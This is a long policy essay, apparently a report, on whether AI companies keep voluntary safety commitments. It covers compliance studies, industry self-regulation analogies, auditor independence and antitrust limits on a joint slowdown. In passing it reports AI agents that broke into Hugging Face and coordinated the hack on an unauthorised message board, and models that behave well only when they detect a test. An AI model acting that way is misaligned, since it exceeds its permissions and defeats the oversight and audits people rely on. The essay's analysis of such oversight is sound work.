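Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published, but the companies had never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company could therefore keep a promise in private and score zero on it. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, because a detailed public account might help a thief.

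The scores can also be too generous. A company earned a point for describing a practice, and nobody checked whether its staff followed it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures what it could document, and its real compliance may have been higher or lower.

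The study also cannot show how the companies would have behaved without the promises. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the promises reflected good behaviour more than they caused it. Altman described the accord's effect on OpenAI in the same way to *Politico*.

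One result might support his idea of power between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical advice partly to help its members keep such commitments, and a company that meets its rivals regularly may not want to be the only one with nothing to report. But the members were also the companies most involved in building frontier models, so they would probably have had more safety work to report even without the forum.

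The companies also had more reason to expect a law then. When the White House announced the promises, it said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Biden signed the order that October, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, about three weeks after the period the study covers. The companies may therefore have scored higher than they would have without that pressure.

### The promises in Seoul

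On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later, and the twenty include all six of the accord's signatories.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risks enough, a much stronger promise than anything in the accord. According to the law firm Freshfields, they were to publish the details before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025, where Vance complained about hand-wringing over safety.

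METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the commitments, lists twelve companies that have published a policy. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had still not done so about nine months after the Paris summit. They seem to have faced very few consequences for missing the deadline.

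However, all six of the accord's signatories published frameworks. These companies have a good record on promises that anyone can check, such as publishing a framework, so all six will probably have hired an auditor by the end of December.

The frameworks themselves are less reassuring. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how well each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. More worryingly, they found that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

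Even if a safety framework were precise, staff might not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' undisclosed changes, compares successive versions of Anthropic's policy. In an early version, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In a later version, it said it would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

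Anthropic announced this change and said it wanted commitments that one company could realistically keep in the current environment. It also dropped a commitment to delete model weights. In the announcement, it discussed removing hard commitments in general but did not mention that one.

Under the new condition, Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when a rival is catching up, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how one company's weaker standards can give its competitors a commercial reason to weaken theirs, since safety work takes money and time.

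The best argument for Altman's view is that a pause promised jointly by all six companies could in theory solve this problem, but the accord contains no such pause. In Seoul, companies did jointly promise to stop if risks became intolerable, yet Anthropic still made its own promise conditional. Each company in Seoul also set its own threshold for intolerable risk, so it could move the threshold without openly breaking its word.

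At the time, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. He also said formal regulation would have to back it up later, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Responsible Care

Nash surveyed trade associations' safety codes and found that associations tend to adopt them when the public thinks an industry is dangerous or cannot control itself. The American chemical industry was in that position after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

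The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't limit how much pollution they could emit. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but it chose its own target and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

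King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions every year. The data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

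A big factory usually pollutes more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a facility of a given size should emit in each branch of the industry in each year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the facility's size, E* is its expected emissions, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated from the data. If E is the facility's actual emissions, a positive E − E* means that it was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale, combined them into a score for each firm, and measured how fast the scores improved.

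Firms with worse scores were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, since the standard deviation of annual improvement was about 0.4.

The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

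Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a company could truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care. But the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme. Their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, other things being equal, while the members' rate rose by less than two. This may be because the programme turned public attention towards the companies that had not joined. If the accord has a similar effect, Microsoft and Amazon may feel more pressure from it than the companies that signed.

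King and Lenox think that dirty firms used membership as cover. Outsiders saw careful and careless companies with the same programme and the same signed principles. After an accident, a member could point to the codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others.

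The comparison is limited because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and because the programme also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which the study did not measure. It is still a useful warning about the accord, which also sets out procedures and has no penalties.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, though no law required it.

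They had a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO sends teams of experienced operators, including people from other utilities, to examine each plant. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides on them, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The inspection reports are confidential. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. INPO's rating also affects what the company pays for insurance, and its pressure can lead to executives being replaced or a shutdown. Some utilities resisted in the first five years, and senior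 executives responded by giving INPO more authority.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes how chief executives in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had to explain their results to each other. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one chief executive said. Altman hopes for this sort of power between companies, and it seems to have worked in the nuclear industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, found self-regulation surprisingly successful.

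INPO worked alongside a regulator, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every plant and can close one. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC an assessment of a troubled plant, and that the NRC inspected each time and once ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked having the NRC close its plant.

The evidence for INPO is also less exact than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members, and the NRC also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island. The watchdog group POGO collected complaints from the 1980s that the NRC had deferred to the industry, including one from a commissioner who thought the agency was undermining its own work. A government can easily start to rely on an industry's inspectors and neglect its own. Clayton's task force could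 make the same mistake once the companies' auditors begin to report.

AI companies would also find INPO harder to copy than oil companies might. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used similar technology and had few secrets to protect from each other. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's test records would learn a great deal that Anthropic wants to hide from OpenAI.

### How the accord compares

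These cases suggest that companies are most likely to keep voluntary promises when outsiders can measure whether they do, somebody with influence sees the results, and the government can step in. The accord does poorly on all three, although the December deadlines help with the first.

Whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether it has an internal safety team, at least on paper. But the chemical companies also had the right staff and procedures, and their emissions did not fall faster as a result. The accord's closest equivalent to emissions would be the number of times a company's models reach outside systems without permission, along with the number of test runs. The clause on hacking already implies a target of zero incidents. The minimum standards due by the end of January would be much more useful if they required every company to count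 these incidents in the same way.

Someone outside the company also has to see the results. The public need not see everything. INPO's reports are confidential, but its ratings affect insurers, and the regulator can learn of a serious problem. Under the accord, the results go to the company's own board, which also wants the next model released. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, describing what they did about each one and what they changed. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but none of the December commitments includes one. Anthropic has had a web page that lists its earlier commitments beside what it did about each, so a format already exists.

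The threat of government action is harder to judge. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave, and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." That language is stronger than anything in the accord, and the government's clash with Anthropic in June showed that it was willing to act against a developer.

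But a nuclear operator knows what the NRC requires and how it can enforce those requirements. The task force has published no comparable rules, so a company may reasonably conclude that its standing with the White House matters more than its safety record. A bill with a real chance of passing the new Congress would be a clearer threat, as would the state and European laws that already apply.

The December deadlines could give an early indication of whether the companies will keep their promises. If a company has no auditor in January and the task force does nothing, the other five will see that the promise is not being enforced.

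## Can checks that the companies pay for be independent?

The companies' promise to hire auditors by 31 December should be easy to keep, because hardly anyone objects to it. Altman asked for independent auditors before the accord existed, the White House set the deadline, and the campaigners who wrote to the Senate want outside evaluations to be compulsory. The disagreement is about the accord's terms, which let each company choose its auditor, pay it and replace it the next year. An auditor that reports a serious problem therefore risks losing the client.

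### What an audit would examine

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out how outsiders should audit frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with co-authors at dozens of organisations, proposes that auditors verify what a developer says about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the company's products, the models it uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

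An auditor can verify a claim only if evidence could disprove it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI defined a "safety claim" as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated. For example, an auditor could test "Our agents cannot reach the internet from the test network" by looking for an open route, but could not test "We take security seriously." The safety cases Altman wants would be built from such safety claims.

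OpenAI wants its assessors to check whether the evidence for a safety case is sound, whether staff met the case's conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting around restrictions. It also wants them to attack its safeguards, for instance by trying to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack.

Testing models is not enough if the trouble lies with management. According to Basu's summary of the New York Times report of 29 September, OpenAI executives dismissed warnings from their own staff. If that is right, they might also have dismissed an outside evaluator who found the same problem. But an auditor who could read the warnings and the replies could have told the board about them, or cleared the executives if they had good reasons that the newspaper left out.

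An audit's value therefore depends on the auditor's access. AVERI proposes levels of assurance from limited to very high, with more access at each level, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. An auditor who can only question a model, for example, may learn that it refuses to help build a weapon, but not what its developer does when an alarm goes off. Publishing the level would let readers distinguish a quick audit from a thorough one.

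### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed these terms for half of the factories, chosen at random, and compared those factories with the rest over two years.

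The sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most made textiles.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
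| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended on it in the second year |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 6% |

The usual price of an audit was suspiciously low. An honest audit of a textile factory required three visits a year and laboratory analysis of air and water samples, which cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At that price, the auditor had probably not taken all the samples. The invented readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result.

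The repeat measurements, or back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit, at the same spots in the factory. They also gave the researchers a way to score each auditor. For each pollutant p, they calculated

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

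Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories audited under the new terms than in the other group. The dirtiest factories had improved the most.

### What carries over to AI

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly when the factory was not its customer. So one can worry about the accord's audits without doubting the integrity of any AI evaluator.

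The old system also had sensible rules on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Nearly three in ten readings were still false. Qualifications and rotation, which people often suggest for AI auditors, were evidently not enough.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They argue that each change depends on the others. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the readings. If the pay is high but nobody checks, the auditor can keep the money and skip the work. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

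In a version for AI, the six signatories could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign them evaluators, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and their skills differ, but a company at least could not pick the most lenient one.

An AI agent's behaviour is harder to measure than a factory's pollution. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same standard procedures to measure the same chemicals. There is no standard procedure for measuring an agent's tendency to break out of a test network, so two competent teams could get different answers. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A model that detects a test and behaves well during it creates much the same problem.

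Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories by shutting them or having their electricity cut off. The researchers traced 4,269 warnings and penalties that followed inspections of the factories in their sample. They think emissions fell because the factories knew that this regulator would now receive reliable reports. Under the accord, an honest report goes to the company's own board, so signatories that copied the whole Gujarat scheme might get truthful audits but few improvements. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

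### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has gone further than the accord calls for in at least one respect, by letting assessors work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company presents this as keeping its promises under the accord. He finds that plausible and is glad OpenAI did it without being forced, but he thinks it falls short of the employee-like access Altman pledged on 12 September.

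Transluce, a nonprofit, agrees about the access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says the terms of its pilot are not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its staff are to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

| What an auditor would want to see | What Transluce gets |
|---|---|
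| The models, including unreleased ones | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| The models' reasoning | The raw "chain of thought", the working a model writes out before it answers |
| The company's own tests and their results | Selected alignment tests and a large number of records from past runs |
| The argument that a model is safe | Safety case documents |
| Anything else that turns out to matter | It may ask, and OpenAI decides |

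The arrangement in the last row gives OpenAI a good deal of control, but Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and desk costs but pays it no fee. But a research group may care more about access than about money. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, the details of which are still open. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism in the first report, much as an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient.

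In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. An auditor under these terms would struggle to find out whether executives had ignored a warning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

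### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. By 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. If it applied to whole evaluation organisations, each would depend more on a single company.

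The fear about secrets is reasonable, but secret facts can also be relevant to safety, such as how a company trained a model to hide less of its reasoning.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased at the time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so the directors would learn of a similar discovery even if the public did not.

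Evaluators have published unwelcome findings under comparable conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Every auditor could include such a statement as a simple protection for readers.

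In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development. NPR says the report caused concern in the field, and it came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If METR had simply been trying to please the company, it would probably have published the report at another time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also needs employees who will speak freely, and OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in the week of the accord. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October, the day before Altman's *Vanity Fair* interview about the accord, and the three published a four-page letter on 8 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over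 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's 9 October statement about the three safety researchers it had fired. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

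The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had said in person, but never in writing, that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Wang says the company objected to Wang opening an executive's email, although it had granted that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on Wang's request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

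Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have privacy or legal reasons for saying little. But either way, OpenAI employees who saw METR's contact dismissed will think hard before answering an assessor's questions, unless the company makes very clear what staff may say.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, since METR was among the four groups it named in November. The concern about access looks better founded, given the limits that Transluce and NPR describe, though no public evidence connects those limits to the firings.

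### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define an auditor, which Avani Desai, chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, calls a critical gap. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the text does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work.

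Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an independent review of the auditors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited firms. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Gujarat's certified auditors are a reason to doubt that these requirements would work unless the rules also change who hires and pays the auditors.

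Several groups have started to write standards. The professional body for American accountants and a partner called AIUC now offer a package that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai mentions it as a promising step. Testing every quarter is useful because an agent can change a great deal between annual audits.

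Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the standard full of loopholes. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether they currently work for the company they are assessing or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

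Investment by a competitor could also compromise an assessor's independence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers might still question Goodfire's independence. A rule against assessing a shareholder's competitors would remove that doubt.

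AVERI has tried to stay financially independent of the companies. It accepts free use of frontier developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who want more accountability. Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will demand audits even if governments don't. An insurer that has to pay for a break-in would want an accurate report, so it would be a better client for an auditor than the company under review.

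### The auditors so far

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has named an outside evaluator. In September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its frontier models, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Accenture is large enough to afford losing a client, but it had also formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's customers. Desai wants auditors to disclose and manage this sort of tie, but the accord doesn't address it.

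Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named an auditor by early December. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around mid-January, so its list of what OpenAI let it see and refused to show it may be among the first public evidence of how these checks work in practice.

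## Can companies or countries go further alone?

If an honest auditor tells a company in January that its next model is not ready, the company has to decide whether to wait while its rivals carry on. In September, Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace, but each wanted other companies to slow down too, and Altman also wanted a deal between the United States and China.

### Why waiting is hard

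Suppose two companies each choose either to race or to be careful, which means holding a model back until the safety work is finished. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for company A and then for company B.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A does better by racing, because it wins B's customers and scores 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it scores 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead two companies to race even when both sincerely want to be careful.

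A fine can change the result. In this table, racing always gains a company one point, so a company does better not to race once the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds one point. A fine of 2 points is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the companies that race. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 points.

Verification can help even without a fine if the companies make the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the scores are monthly. A company that races in secret gains 1 extra point a month until its rival notices and races too, after which it scores 1 a month instead of 3. If the rival notices within a month, the company soon loses more than it gained. If the rival takes a year to notice, the company has gained 12 points, which six months of open racing would cancel out. By then it may have a lead that nobody can close.

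The table also assumes that winning the race is worth 4. If the winner might well lose control of its own model, winning could be worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to be careful as long as the other is, and would need only good evidence that the other is keeping its word. Altman talks about AI roughly this way, while Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" fits the original table much better. If the table is applied to countries instead of companies, much of their disagreement about China is about how much winning is worth.

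### What competition law forbids

In his first *Vanity Fair* interview, on 11 September, Altman said that AI companies would need antitrust exemptions to talk about slowing down together, Stan reports. The main rule on agreements in antitrust, the American term for competition law, is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. It forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, even without a written agreement. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

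A joint slowdown is risky under antitrust law because customers gain when companies compete to improve their products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous.

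The law still leaves companies a good deal of room, as these examples suggest.

| What the companies do | Likely position without an exemption |
|---|---|
| One company pauses its own training by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several write a common test for whether an agent can escape, open to all developers | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| They warn each other about a security flaw | Usually lawful if they keep to the flaw |
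| They agree that nobody will train a larger model before June | Serious risk of breaking the law |
| They agree to keep prices up during a pause | Illegal |

Two days after the interview, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to ABC News. This does not conflict with what he said in the interview, because he wanted the exemption for discussions about slowing down together. A company can hire an auditor or pause its own training without making an agreement with a rival, and it can usually help write a shared standard.

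In practice, a shared safety standard is hard to separate from an agreement to slow down. If six companies adopt the same test and promise not to release a model that fails it, they have also agreed on a reason for all of them to delay. This may be part of why the accord doesn't mention pace, although none of the signatories has said so.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four consumers filed a class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), those who might have lost out are paying subscribers.

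*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust case built almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In their complaint, the plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

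The lawsuit does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs will still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, because each company could decide to do so for its own reasons. Altman's remark about not waiting is weak evidence of an agreement if he meant work that OpenAI could do by itself. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the company because it confirms that rivals were talking, though not that they agreed on a pace.

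### Proposals for an exemption

Members of Congress had proposed an AI antitrust exemption before the September calls for a slowdown. In June Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered one as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a similar bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in their own work on the defence bill.

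The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce certain security risks, including loss of control and AI that improves itself, though its sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American models. Google supported it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

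To use the exemption for a joint delay, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement serving another purpose was insubstantial.

That could be difficult. A six-month pause would also save each company a lot of money on computing, and it might preserve Anthropic's lead or give OpenAI time to catch up. A court would have to decide whether such benefits were insubstantial.

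The bill requires officials to withhold the notices from the public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed the test or was likely to increase the risks overall. Under Latta's version, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, would also have been notified and could have sought an injunction.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was openly hostile to the idea of an antitrust exemption in September, a month before he emerged as a vice-chair of the task force. He said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, but the administration also called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's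 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the big AI companies and not allies of the White House, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about a coordinated slowdown. Most of them, too, opposed a formal exemption. Several thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In a well-known example, steel pipe makers packed a fire-safety association's meeting in 1980 to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of its code.

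The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. This seems the best first step for shared tests and incident reports, because it needs no vote in Congress and the department can set conditions. But private plaintiffs could still sue. American guidance or an American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, there is nobody to ask for a waiver.

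A binding safety rule would avoid much of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to pass the same test before release, companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. One of the Chamber's specialists preferred this kind of regulation to any exemption. Altman wants a similar federal framework, so an exemption matters most if Congress fails to pass one.

### Altman's one-page deal with China

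A law in Washington cannot slow down a laboratory in Beijing. Altman told *Fortune* on 11 September that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they agreed on AI. As Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports, he thought the deal could fit on one page and would have two parts:

- rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment, which a developer would have to meet before going ahead
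- oversight by both countries or an international body, to catch anyone who broke the rules or was running away with too much power

Altman did not think a ban on AI that continuously improves itself would be enough. He accepted that each country fears the other getting superintelligence first, but said that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win.

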